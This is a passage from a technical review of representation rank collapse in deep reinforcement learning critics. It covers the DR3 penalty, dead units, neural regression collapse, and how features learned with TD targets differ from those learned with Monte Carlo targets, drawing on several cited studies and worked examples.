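In offline SARSA, practically every next state-action pair is also the current pair of another transition, so its length also counts in the first term. A dot product is never larger than the average of the two vectors' squared lengths, so the whole sum is at least (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared lengths. The best way to lower it is therefore to keep the features short.

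An unseen pair adds no squared length of its own. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the current features are (1, 0). If the features of the unseen pair are (2, 0), the transition contributes 1 − 1.98 = −0.98. If they are (10, 0), it contributes −8.9. If the pair were in the data, its squared length of 100 would outweigh this reduction. The derivation treats φ(s′, a′) as a constant, as TD learning does, so these features can grow only because the same weights produce both vectors.

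The derivation assumes that the critic already fits its targets exactly and that the noise acts in the same directions as the training updates, though the true form of the noise in a deep network is unknown. But Kumar and colleagues could test one of the theory's predictions, that a good critic with small dot products will not stay that way. They started DQN and CQL from such a critic and continued the offline training. The dot products rose and performance declined immediately, although the training loss stayed small. In the game Asterix, CQL's score dropped from 5,000 to about 2,000.

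### The DR3 penalty

This theory suggests penalising the dot products directly as a remedy. DR3 does this by adding a constant times the sum of φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) to the loss of an existing offline algorithm. Starting from the same good critic in Asterix, CQL with DR3 declined only to about 4,300.

Kumar and colleagues tested DR3 on 17 Atari games with CQL and with random ensemble mixture (REM), which trains 200 value outputs on shared features and uses random mixtures of them. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the whole of training, so a method that reaches a high score and then loses it does badly:

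| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

These averages include some large losses. With 1% of the data, DR3 lowered CQL's final score in Demon Attack from 1,970 to 386, and with 5% it lowered the score in BeamRider from 1,898 to 786. Outside Atari, the gains were greatest in long tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze, CQL alone scored close to 0 on each of two datasets after three million gradient steps, while CQL with DR3 scored 26 and 28. DR3 also improved results for a robot arm that learned from images to take objects out of drawers.

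DR3 improved CQL's median Atari score by 31.5%, more than twice the 14.1% improvement from the singular-value penalty. It also stopped the effective rank from collapsing in DQN and CQL, even though DR3 contains no term for rank. An agent could lower the dot products that DR3 penalizes by scaling down all its features, without changing the effective rank.

REM does not fit this pattern. REM alone had a much higher effective rank than REM with DR3, but it scored worse and its dot products grew. Kumar and colleagues suspect that REM's 200 outputs, with their random targets, keep the features varied without making them useful. They conclude that extremely low rank goes with poor performance, but that high rank does not guarantee good performance. The link between extremely low rank and poor performance is also disputed. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues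 (2026) trained critics that kept learning after their rank collapsed. They also cite an earlier offline study by Gulcehre and colleagues in which rank was a poor guide to performance.

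## Fourth view: low rank comes from ordinary network training

Kumar and colleagues' controls changed the targets and kept the network the same. Other researchers changed the network and kept the bootstrapped targets, and found that the rank can rise or collapse this way too. On the fourth view, low rank is a common by-product of gradient descent, and a critic loses rank for much the same reasons as a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The activation function, learning rate, data and number of outputs would then explain low rank better than the value objective does.

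### Rank and score in offline agents

The broadest evidence comes from Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. They trained offline agents in three settings and measured effective rank with the same 99% threshold as Kumar and colleagues:

- bsuite, a set of small problems such as balancing a pole. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units.
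- Atari games, with a convolutional network and 512 features. Standard runs took 2 million gradient steps, but some took 20 million or 100 million.
- SeekAvoid, a task in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, so its network included a memory module called an LSTM.

In a narrow range of Atari settings, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank tended to score higher. With more kinds of models and a wider range of settings, this link disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank scored as well as the best ones from the narrow range, and some with high rank played badly. Rank and score were not strongly correlated in DeepMind Lab either.

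The link depended on the activation function, which is the nonlinearity applied to each unit. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, while a tanh unit squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare. The table shows how much higher the average normalised score was for networks above the median rank than for the rest:

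| Game | ReLU networks | tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 0.185 ± 0.118 |

They repeated this with three other cut-offs. The difference was statistically significant in all eight comparisons for ReLU, but in only three of eight for tanh.

Nobody can set a network's rank directly, so Gulcehre and colleagues compared runs that happened to end with high or low rank. Those runs also differed in learning rate and other settings. The researchers call these numbers treatment effects, but they acknowledge that a bad learning rate could lower both the rank and the score without either affecting the other.

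### Three phases of offline Q-learning

Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of an offline DQN agent with ReLU units:

1. The rank collapses within a handful of gradient steps, sometimes to a single digit, and then starts to recover. The agent learns only simple behaviour, but the collapse does not make it play worse.
2. The rank rises and usually levels off, while the agent learns more complex behaviour and scores well.
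3. The rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it.

Not every run goes through all three phases. The agent did in Ms. Pac-Man, but it never left the first phase in Ice Hockey, where the recordings came from a poor player and contained mostly random behaviour.

A low final rank can therefore mean that training has barely started or that it has gone on too long. This also explains how rank varied with learning rate. After a million steps, rank was highest at intermediate learning rates, because networks with low rates were still in the first phase and those with high rates were already in the third. By 20 million steps, the peak had moved toward lower learning rates.

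The third phase is the one that resembles implicit under-parameterization, and Gulcehre and colleagues saw it only in offline TD learning. They suspect it starts with errors in the target network's estimates for actions missing from the data. In most Atari games, networks with larger value errors did have lower rank after 20 million steps. This part of their account is close to the later explanation by Kumar and colleagues, in which unseen actions are also the cause.

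### What changes the final rank

The next comparison starts from a ReLU network trained on all the Asterix data with a learning rate of 0.0003, and changes one setting at a time:

| Change | Difference in final effective rank |
|---|---|
| tanh instead of ReLU | +67.0 ± 7.1 |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 | −54.2 ± 7.5 |
| New target network every 200 steps instead of every 2,500 | −15.2 ± 8.2 |
| Extra loss that favours flat minima (SAM) | −10.1 ± 8.3 |
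| Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9.4 ± 8.3 |
| Auxiliary contrastive loss (CURL), weight 0.001 | +8.1 ± 8.3 |
| 5% of the data | +5.1 ± 8.3 |

CURL trains the network to give similar features to a game image and a randomly altered copy of it. When the CURL loss had a low weight, it had no clear effect on rank. With a weight of about 1, it prevented the rank collapse, but the agents played worse.

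The activation function and the learning rate clearly affect rank the most in this table, which is the best quantitative support for the fourth view. Only the third row changes the bootstrapping, and its result counts against this view. Updating the targets more often lowered the rank, as Kumar and colleagues would expect, though by less than a quarter as much as changing the activation function raised it. None of the changes removes bootstrapping altogether, so the table cannot show whether doing that would matter more than switching to tanh.

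The role of data is less clear than the last row suggests. In a separate experiment on dataset size, rank and score both dropped severely in agents trained on 5% of the recordings, and dropped less in agents trained on more.

### Dead units

A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs 0 for every input. Its column in the feature matrix is then all zeros and adds nothing to the rank. If 450 of 512 features are dead, the effective rank is at most 62. The gradient through a dead unit is also 0, so the unit can recover only if the layers below it change.

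Gulcehre and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units. At the end of training, the number of dead units correlated strongly with the loss of rank. Few units were dead in the first phase, so the early collapse must have another cause.

The DeepMind Lab experiments provide a cleaner test. The output features of the standard LSTM, which uses tanh, kept their rank. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU inside the LSTM, or replaced the LSTM with an ordinary ReLU network, the rank became very small. All of these networks were trained with bootstrapping, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to cause the collapse.

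More recent results from online agents are consistent with this. In *Hadamard Representation*, Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained DQN on eight Atari games and counted dormant units, which give nearly the same output for every input. About 60% of ReLU units became dormant, compared with about 40% of tanh units. The tanh networks had substantially higher effective rank but scored worse. Kooi and colleagues point out that a dormant ReLU unit outputs 0 and has no effect, while a dormant tanh unit stays near 1 or −1 and adds a constant to whatever it feeds into. In Seaquest, these constants grew until they contributed about as much to the value estimates as the working units did.

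Bootstrapped training does not always lead to low rank, even with a standard agent. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the effective rank of an ordinary online DQN agent rose from about 107 to about 119, out of 128, over 40 million steps in a simplified version of Breakout. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) found that agents with different self-supervised losses often converged to the same rank, and that the differences in rank did not correlate with scores.

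Dead units can be a better warning sign than rank in long runs. Gulcehre and colleagues tried choosing the learning rate that gave either the highest rank or the fewest dead units, without testing the agents in the game. They scored each choice by its regret, where lower is better. After 2 million steps, the regret was 0.24 for rank and 0.45 for dead units. After 20 million steps, when most of the networks had lost their rank, it was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units.

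### Imitators and passive learners

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning on the same recordings to predict which action the recorded player took, without estimating values. With standard settings, its network's rank did not collapse, while DQN's did. DQN still scored higher and was more robust when the researchers shifted or rescaled the game images.

At high learning rates, behaviour cloning also produced dead units, low rank and poor play, so rank collapse is not unique to value learning. But DQN collapsed at lower learning rates than behaviour cloning, which the fourth view does not explain. Dead units may be how a network loses rank, with the bootstrapped objective making them more likely.

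Another comparison, a tandem experiment, tests whether the problem is reusing the same data too often. An active agent learns by playing the game, while a passive agent with the same design learns from the same batches in the same order. Both reuse the data equally, but the passive agent ended up with lower rank and usually played far worse. The difference in rank was too small to explain the difference in play. Agents trained with Adam scored higher than those trained with RMSProp but tended to have lower rank.

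In a variant of this experiment, the passive agent started as a copy of an active agent that had already trained for 50 million frames. The active agent then stopped learning and only supplied data. The results depended on how the copy continued to learn:

| Method | Effective rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Stayed flat | Collapsed |
| Monte Carlo regression | Rose | Fell, usually by less |
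| Behaviour value estimation | Rose | Fell, usually by less |

Behaviour value estimation bootstraps from the next action in the data, as offline SARSA does. Its rise in rank is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the third view and fits the finding that offline SARSA kept dot products low. The Q-learning result makes it harder to explain performance by rank, because the agent lost its ability to play without any drop in rank.

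### Neural regression collapse

Low rank can result from dead units or bad targets, but it can also be the best solution to an ordinary regression problem. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of neural regression collapse, in which the features of a network with n outputs shrink to a subspace with about n dimensions late in training. This collapse usually requires weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights.

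The reason is simple for a network with one output. Suppose that the features φ(s) can take any values, and that training minimises the average over all states of

½(w·φ(s) + b − y(s))² + ½λ₁‖φ(s)‖² + ½λ₂‖w‖²

where y(s) is the target, b is a bias, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. (Real weight decay applies to the weights that produce the features, and the second term stands in for that.) Any part of φ(s) that is perpendicular to w has no effect on the output but still adds to the penalty. At the minimum, this part must be 0, so the features of every state lie on a single line in the direction of w.

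The penalty can be tiny. If σ is the standard deviation of the targets and ȳ their mean, the network's output at the minimum is

ȳ + (1 − √(λ₁λ₂)/σ)(y(s) − ȳ)

provided that √(λ₁λ₂) is less than σ. With σ = 5 and both penalties at 0.01, the outputs are only 0.2% closer to the mean than the targets are, but the features have already collapsed completely. Without any penalty, the perpendicular part can be anything, and the features can fill all their dimensions.

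None of this involves bootstrapping. If it carries over to critics, a critic with one output, weight decay and long enough training should end up with nearly one-dimensional features even on Monte Carlo targets. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that features keep about as many dimensions as the targets have independent directions. They trained a network to predict four closely related running times of the same computation, and its features collapsed to about one dimension instead of four. Agents such as DQN have one output per action, so their features could keep more dimensions than a single-output critic's. But the values of different actions in the same state are often similar, so DQN's features might collapse further than its number of outputs suggests.

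The evidence for regression collapse comes from these experiments:

| Study | Tasks | Outputs | What led to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriopoulos and colleagues | Imitating robot controllers and human drivers, estimating age from photographs | 1 to 3 | Weight decay |
| Rangamani and Unal | Similar tasks, running times, artificial data | 1 to 10 | Weight decay |
| Dong and colleagues | Imitating robot controllers, artificial targets computed from images | 2 to 25 | Weight decay, dropout or greater depth |

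The last row refers to Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*. None of the three studies trained a critic. Two of them mention value functions as an important use of regression, and Dong and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The closest case is the four-room experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, where a network trained on a single exact value function learned 16 near copies of it. That looks like regression collapse, but they did not measure collapse.

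Collapse also did some harm on five robot tasks, where Dong and colleagues found that collapsed networks had higher test errors. They attribute this to the features having fewer dimensions than the targets, counting dimensions along curved surfaces as well as flat ones. In a task with six outputs, for example, the targets had about 5.3 dimensions and the features of one collapsed network had 3.6. A single value function varies in only one dimension, so this explanation would not apply to a critic with one output and a fixed policy. Such a critic could still have trouble when its policy changes, like the one-feature critic in the stay-or-switch environment.

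### Why Monte Carlo critics kept their rank

Regression collapse seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' finding that rank did not collapse with Monte Carlo targets, but there are several ways both could be right.

One factor is weight decay, though Kumar and colleagues took their Atari settings from Dopamine, a library of standard agents whose DQN does not use it. Rangamani and Unal trained image networks to predict a driver's speed and steering angle. The networks with little or no weight decay reached a low error without collapsing, while one with a weight decay of 0.005 did collapse. But Andriopoulos and colleagues saw a small amount of collapse even without weight decay, probably because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Dong and colleagues also produced collapse with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and with deeper networks, using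 little or no weight decay.

Training length also matters. Dong and colleagues prove that the best solution stays collapsed as the penalties shrink gradually to 0, but a weak penalty takes many steps to have an effect. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies a weight that the loss does not use by 1 − ηλ, so the weight takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fall to roughly a third of its size. Andriopoulos and colleagues used 0.01 for both in the Swimmer task, which gives 10,000 steps, and they trained for about 4 million. The standard Atari runs of Gulcehre and colleagues lasted 2 million steps, but with their default learning rate of 0.00003 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the same shrinkage would take more than 300 million.

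Rangamani and Unal also found that collapse began only after the training and test errors had levelled off. Monte Carlo returns are noisy and take a long time to fit, so an Atari critic may never train long enough for collapse to begin.

The two groups of researchers also measured different things. Those who study regression collapse measure the share of the features' squared length that lies outside the top n directions. Effective rank uses singular values that are not squared, which gives small directions much more weight. For example, a critic might have 512 features, with one singular value of 100 and 511 of 0.1. Only 0.05% of the squared length lies outside the first direction, so the features have almost completely collapsed to a line. But the small singular values add up to 51.1, about a third of the total, and the effective rank is 497. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection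 on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) applies the threshold to squared singular values, which would give a rank of 1 here. Kumar and colleagues report only the version without squaring, so their Monte Carlo critics could have had a high effective rank even if one direction dominated the features.

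## Do bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets leave different features?

Le Lan and colleagues worked out which feature span a critic learns through Monte Carlo regression and which it learns through TD learning, when both methods predict the same value functions for the same policy. In most environments the two spans differ. This fits the second view, that bootstrapping itself affects the features, because the spans should be the same if the values alone determine them, as the first view holds.

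The difference between bootstrapped and Monte Carlo features appears when a critic predicts more independent value functions than it has features. Some error then has to remain, and the two methods can distribute it differently across the value functions. With enough features, both methods can fit every target exactly, and the theory doesn't determine what any spare features represent.

### Three learning rules

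Suppose a critic predicts the values of several cumulants under a fixed policy. Let G be the matrix with one row per state and one column per cumulant. The correct values are the columns of MG, where M is the successor representation (I − γP)⁻¹. Let Ξ be the diagonal matrix of the states' training weights.

Le Lan and colleagues also analysed the residual gradient method, which drops the stop-gradient. The results for d features are:

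| Learning rule | Span of the features |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | The top d left singular vectors of MG |
| TD learning | The top d invariant subspace of MGGᵀΞ |
| Residual gradient | MF, where F holds the top d left singular vectors of G |

(The singular vectors here use an inner product that weights the states by Ξ.)

The Monte Carlo result is the principal-component theorem that Bellemare and colleagues used. The residual gradient result follows from a similar argument. The residual gradient method minimises the size of (I − γP)ΦW − G, where W holds the readout weights, so (I − γP)Φ has to fit the cumulants. The best fit is F, and multiplying it by M gives the features. In effect, the method finds the most important directions among the rewards and then computes their values.

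With one cumulant and one feature, all three rules give the value function as the feature. They give different features once there are more cumulants than features. An example is the two-state chain from the second view, with P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]] and γ = 0.5, where the critic has one feature and two cumulants and training weights both states equally.

| Cumulants | Monte Carlo | TD | Residual gradient |
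|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 in state 1; reward of 1 in state 2 | (0.84, 0.54) | (0.71, 0.71) | Undetermined |
| Reward of 2 in state 1; reward of 1 in state 2 | (0.93, 0.36) | (0.93, 0.38) | (0.95, 0.32) |

In the first row, G is the identity matrix. TD learning finds the constant function, and the Monte Carlo feature is about 12 degrees away. The residual gradient loss is the same for every possible feature, because the singular values of the identity matrix are all equal. In the second row, the Monte Carlo and TD features are less than one degree apart. Doubling one reward changed the TD feature by 23 degrees, so the choice of cumulants can matter more than the choice between these two methods.

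The features also depend on the discount. With identity cumulants and γ = 0.9, the Monte Carlo feature becomes (0.75, 0.66), only 4 degrees from the constant function. As γ approaches 1, the constant function dominates the successor representation under either method, so any remaining difference must be in the second and later features.

### How TD learning reaches an invariant subspace

The formula for TD learning is derived from the points where training can stop. The readout stops changing when the TD errors are uncorrelated with the features, and the features stop changing when the errors passed back through the readout weights produce no update. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and no feature is redundant, the features span an invariant subspace of MGGᵀΞ.

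Usually there are many such subspaces. To find out which ones training can actually settle on, they make stronger assumptions:

- The features of each state can change freely, as if they were entries in a table.
- The readout reaches its TD solution before every change in the features.
- The cumulants form the identity matrix, so there is one for each state.
- Training weights all states equally.
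- P has a full set of real eigenvectors, and its d-th largest eigenvalue is larger than the next one.

The matrix MGGᵀΞ is then proportional to M, which has the same eigenvectors as P. If the features also start out perpendicular to one another with length 1, their equation simplifies, apart from a constant factor in the speed, to

dΦ/dt = γ(I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦK

where K is the inverse of AᵀA and A is Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ. The matrix K changes how fast the features move but not where they can stop. PΦ gives the average value of each feature at the next step, and I − ΦΦᵀ removes whatever the current features can already express. The features therefore move toward the part of their own future that they cannot yet express. They stop when nothing is left, which is exactly when their span is invariant under P.

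For example, suppose TD learning in the two-state chain starts from the Monte Carlo feature, (0.84, 0.54). Its average next value is (0.81, 0.69), whose entries are closer to equal. The feature keeps turning in that direction until it reaches (0.71, 0.71), which equals its own average next value.

The other eigenvector, (1, −5), is also a possible stopping point. A feature that started exactly there would stay forever, but a small displacement would grow. For a single feature of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a small displacement toward an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ grows at the rate

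γ(μ − λ)/(1 − γλ)²

At (1, −5), λ is 0.4 and μ is 1, so the rate is 0.47 and the displacement grows. At the constant function, λ is 1 and μ is 0.4, so the rate is −1.2 and the displacement dies out. The main theorem extends this to d features. If the features span any set of d eigenvectors other than the top d, small displacements grow in a direction that replaces one of them with a missing top eigenvector.

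This rules out the wrong limits but does not prove that TD learning reaches the right one, because the theorem only describes what happens close to each stopping point. In principle, the features could keep moving forever or reach a point where the readout has no solution. In the two-state chain, such points exist when the states are weighted equally and γ exceeds about 0.94. They cannot occur if training weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, and if the policy can reach every state without getting locked into a fixed cycle.

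*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* proves that if the readout is always solved for the current features, the features keep their lengths and the angles between them, as they do in self-predictive learning, so they cannot shrink to zero or merge. If the transition matrix P is also symmetric and the cumulants are the identity matrix, the trace of ΦᵀMΦ rises until the features stop moving. For perpendicular features of length 1, the trace is largest when they span the top eigenvectors of M. In 100 random environments with asymmetric transitions, the trace also tended to rise, but not at every step.

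### The speed of the readout

The assumption that the readout is always solved affects the result. Lyle and Rowland analysed the opposite extreme, in which there are a very large number of random readouts that never change. Under TD learning with random cumulants, their features converge to MZ, where Z is a random matrix. Replacing the TD targets with Monte Carlo targets in their equations gives exactly the same endpoint, though the features take a different path to it.

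The two analyses therefore differ on whether TD learning changes the final features or only the route to them. With solved readouts, the remaining errors are those the current features cannot fix, and TD learning carries them into its targets. If the readouts are fixed and the features can change freely, no such errors need to remain on average, so both methods lead to the same final features.

Ordinary agents train the readout and the features together, so they fall somewhere in between. In the Atari experiments of *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, raising the readouts' learning rate, which brings the agent closer to the theory, usually hurt performance. This was probably because the readouts then absorbed much of the error and left less signal for the features. A working critic therefore may not behave like one with a solved readout.

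### When the two methods agree

If P is symmetric, the agent is as likely to move from s to s′ as from s′ to s. The successor representation is then symmetric too, so its eigenvectors can serve as its singular vectors. Its eigenvalues, 1/(1 − γλ), are all positive, so the eigenvectors and singular vectors also have the same order. Le Lan and colleagues conclude that TD and Monte Carlo training learn the same features in this case, provided that training weights all states equally, the cumulants are perpendicular and have length 1, and there are at least as many cumulants as states.

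An agent that wanders at random through a maze has a symmetric P if bumping into a wall leaves it where it is and no square ends the episode. Small changes break the symmetry. Lyle and Rowland point out that a random walker that always moves to a neighbouring state goes to each neighbour with probability 1/2 from a state with two neighbours, but with probability 1/3 from a state with three. An agent that heads for a goal has a much less symmetric P, since it rarely goes back the way it came.

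The two-state chain is reversible, though not symmetric, because in the long run the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 as often as it moves back. This is true of every two-state chain with moves in both directions. The agent spends five sixths of its time in state 1. If training weights each state by the share of time the agent spends there, and the cumulants are still the identity matrix, the TD feature becomes (0.93, 0.36) and the Monte Carlo feature (0.92, 0.39). They are now less than 2 degrees apart, and neither is close to constant.

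The weights have this effect because Ξ multiplies GGᵀ in the TD formula, so giving a state more weight is like giving it a larger cumulant. Dividing each cumulant by the square root of its state's weight cancels the effect. Both methods then find the constant function exactly, as they would in any reversible environment with these weights and cumulants. The 12-degree gap in this chain arises because training weights the two states equally, although the agent visits one more often than the other. With matching weights and rescaled cumulants, a gap can remain only if movement in the environment has a preferred direction.

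### A cycle that never settles

The simplest such environment is the three-state cycle. Its only real eigenvector is the constant function, which has eigenvalue 1. The other two eigenvalues are complex, −0.5 ± 0.87i, because P rotates every function that averages to zero by 120 degrees.

A two-feature representation should include the constant function, since it has the largest eigenvalue. However, no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains it, because the second feature would have to be a direction that P only rescales, and P rotates every other direction. The only two-dimensional invariant subspace consists of the functions that average to zero, and it is unstable.

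Le Lan and colleagues found that TD learning does not converge here because the span of the features keeps turning. In the equation above, once the features include the constant function, the other feature u moves toward Pu, which is always 120 degrees ahead of it. The speed of u depends only on γ, so it never slows.

The two singular values of M after the constant function's are equal, so every choice of second direction is equally good. With Monte Carlo training, the features stay at whichever choice they reach first, while with TD learning they keep rotating through the same set of spans.

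Le Lan and colleagues prove that the rotation doesn't change the average error when the features are frozen and used to learn the values of random new rewards by TD learning. With γ = 0.5, the squared errors for a reward of 1 in each of the three states in turn add up to 0.64 at every point of the rotation, while the squared lengths of the three value functions add up to 5.14.

The guarantee applies only to the average. For a reward in state 1 alone, the squared error varies between 0 and 0.43 as the features rotate, reaching 0 whenever the value function lies in their span. For an agent with one fixed reward, the features would therefore alternate between improving and getting worse.

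### Tests on random environments

To check the formulas, Le Lan and colleagues generated 30 random transition matrices with 50 states and real eigenvectors. With each learning rule, they trained three features on identity cumulants for 100,000 steps and measured the features' distance from the two reference subspaces. Monte Carlo training recovered the top left singular vectors of the successor representation, and TD learning recovered the top invariant subspace. With symmetric matrices, the two rules converged to the same features.

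These runs used the exact transition matrix, free features and a solved readout, so they satisfy the theorem's assumptions almost exactly, but they provide no evidence about networks. They are useful mainly because the theorem identifies the only subspace that could be stable without proving that TD learning converges to it. In these environments, TD learning did reach that subspace.

### Which features give better values

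Two sets of features can differ without either being better. Le Lan and colleagues compared features learned from bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets by freezing them, drawing a random reward and fitting a new readout to its value function. When the readout is fitted by Monte Carlo regression, the Monte Carlo features are the best possible on average. Lyle and Rowland prove the same for rewards drawn from a normal distribution.

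If TD learning fits the readout, neither the TD features nor the Monte Carlo features are optimal in general. Le Lan and colleagues tested this with one feature in a four-state room. They made the policy increasingly greedy, which increased the difference between the leading left and right singular vectors of the successor representation. As this difference grew, the TD feature came to give a lower error than the Monte Carlo feature.

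Two small examples show both sides of this. The first is the two-state chain, where the left and right singular vectors are 9 degrees apart. The second is the environment from the start, where the agent always moves from A to B and stays there, but with γ = 0.8. There the vectors are 34 degrees apart. The table gives the squared error for a reward of 1 in each state, added over both rewards, with equal weight on the two states:

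| Environment | Feature | Monte Carlo readout | TD readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state chain | Monte Carlo, (0.84, 0.54) | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| Two-state chain | TD, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| From A to B | Monte Carlo, (0.63, 0.77) | 0.60 | 19.0 |
| From A to B | TD, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 17.0 |

In the two-state chain, the Monte Carlo feature is better with either readout, so a TD readout does not always work best with TD features. In the one-way environment, the TD feature does better with the TD readout, although both features do poorly with it. For instance, a reward of 1 in A gives A a true value of 1 and B a true value of 0, but TD learning with the constant feature estimates both values as 2.5. The method used to fit the readout affects the error far more here than the method used to train the features.

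### Targets with several observed rewards

Many agents use n-step targets, which add up n observed rewards before they bootstrap. Le Lan and colleagues sketch how their analysis changes. In the TD formula, (I − γⁿPⁿ)⁻¹ replaces M, and the cumulants become

Gₙ = (I + γP + … + γⁿ⁻¹Pⁿ⁻¹)G

With identity cumulants and equal weights, the formula then reduces to the top invariant subspace of MGₙᵀ. For n = 1, Gₙ is the identity matrix and the result is the top eigenvectors of M, as before. As n grows, Gₙ approaches M, and the product approaches MMᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of M. Ordinary TD learning and Monte Carlo regression are therefore the two ends of one scale. In the two-state chain with γ = 0.5, the feature moves along it as follows:

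| Observed rewards in the target | Feature | Angle from the Monte Carlo feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 12.5° |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.1° |
| 3 | (0.83, 0.56) | 1.7° |
| 5 | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.4° |

Adding one observed reward to the target removes two thirds of the gap. The gap shrinks this fast because γ is only 0.5, so the bootstrapped part of the target soon carries little weight. With γ = 0.99, a target with five observed rewards still gives the critic's estimate a weight of 0.95, and the features can stay closer to the TD end.

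This need not conflict with Lyle and Rowland's result that n-step targets leave the eigenvectors unchanged, because that result describes how errors shrink as predictions approach the correct values. Le Lan and colleagues study what the features converge to when they can't fit all the cumulants, and that endpoint depends on how many rewards the targets already contain.

### Evidence from deep networks

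Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare the features that deep networks learn from bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets. The older experiments by Kumar and colleagues compared effective rank, which can be the same for two sets of features with completely different spans. Their results show that the choice of target can affect a network's features, but they don't show whether those features move toward the eigenvectors or singular vectors in the theory.

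Monte Carlo targets are often unavailable, which is one obstacle to comparing them with bootstrapped targets. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains features to predict the features of states the agent will visit later. The paper defines both a Monte Carlo and a TD version of the loss. The Monte Carlo version needs samples of the future states that each policy would visit, whereas the TD version needs only recorded single steps and can be used to learn about many policies from the same data. The algorithm therefore uses the TD version.

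*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) directly compared the predictions of networks trained with TD and Monte Carlo targets to estimate a robot's chance of completing its task. On one set of tasks, the mean squared error was 0.06 with TD targets and 0.05 with Monte Carlo targets, but a score for consistency over time was 0.87 with TD targets and 0.24 with Monte Carlo targets. On a second set, the errors were both 0.03 and the scores were 0.90 and 0.35. The higher consistency with TD targets fits the idea that bootstrapping links the estimates of successive states, but the difference could come from the readout, the features or the noise in the Monte Carlo targets.

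The network's design also affects how much bootstrapping changes the features. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026) studies critics that start from a random number and refine it into a value over several steps. When the TD targets shift, these steps can compensate for part of the shift, so the features need to change less than in an ordinary critic. The features also spread more evenly over their available directions. Freezing some layers during offline training typically did severe damage to an ordinary critic but much less to a flow-matching critic. Two critics trained on the same kind of bootstrapped targets can therefore develop different features, and a formula based only on P, G and Ξ cannot capture that difference.

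Theoretical work on networks has also started to drop the assumption that each regression is solved before the next begins. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* studies critics with two layers of ReLU units in a specially constructed family of environments. It shows that, in a case where the earlier stages give no reward, critics that are still learning the later stages can already provide useful targets for the earlier ones.

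## Is bootstrapping the cause of lost rank, and does the loss do harm?

Researchers worry about rank mainly because a critic needs plasticity, the ability to keep changing its predictions as the policy improves. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call the decline of this ability capacity loss. Rank is only an indirect sign of plasticity, and researchers also use several others.

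### Rank, inactive units and the ability to learn

Suppose two critics both predict 0 for every state. The first has varied features and readout weights of 0. In the second, every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer is dead. The first critic can start learning a new value function immediately by changing its readout. The second gets no gradient through its features and can change only its bias.

The most direct test is to fit a trained network to new targets. Lyle and colleagues use the outputs of a randomly initialised network as targets, train for a fixed number of steps and measure the remaining error. A higher error means the network has lost capacity.

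Effective rank takes less compute than the neural tangent kernel, but it describes only what the readout can do with the current features. The kernel also accounts for changes in the earlier layers. It is built from the gradient of the critic's output with respect to every weight in the network, computed at each input. Its entries are the dot products of these gradients for all pairs of inputs. If the kernel has full rank, a small change in the weights can move the outputs for those inputs in any combination. The readout weights contribute the term ΦΦᵀ, which has the same rank as the features. The other layers add terms that can raise the kernel's rank but never lower it, so a critic with low-rank features can still have a full-rank kernel.

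The share of dead units is another measure, and it does not determine rank. A critic with 1,536 of its 2,048 units dead can still have a rank of 512, while a critic with no dead units has a rank of 1 if all its units compute multiples of the same function.

Lyle and colleagues also define a feature rank, which is the number of singular values of Φ/√n above a fixed threshold such as 0.01, where n is the number of sampled states. If Φ/√n has three nonzero singular values, each equal to 0.02, both the feature rank and the effective rank are 3. If all the features then shrink tenfold, the feature rank drops to 0 but the effective rank stays at 3.

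### Does bootstrapping lower the rank?

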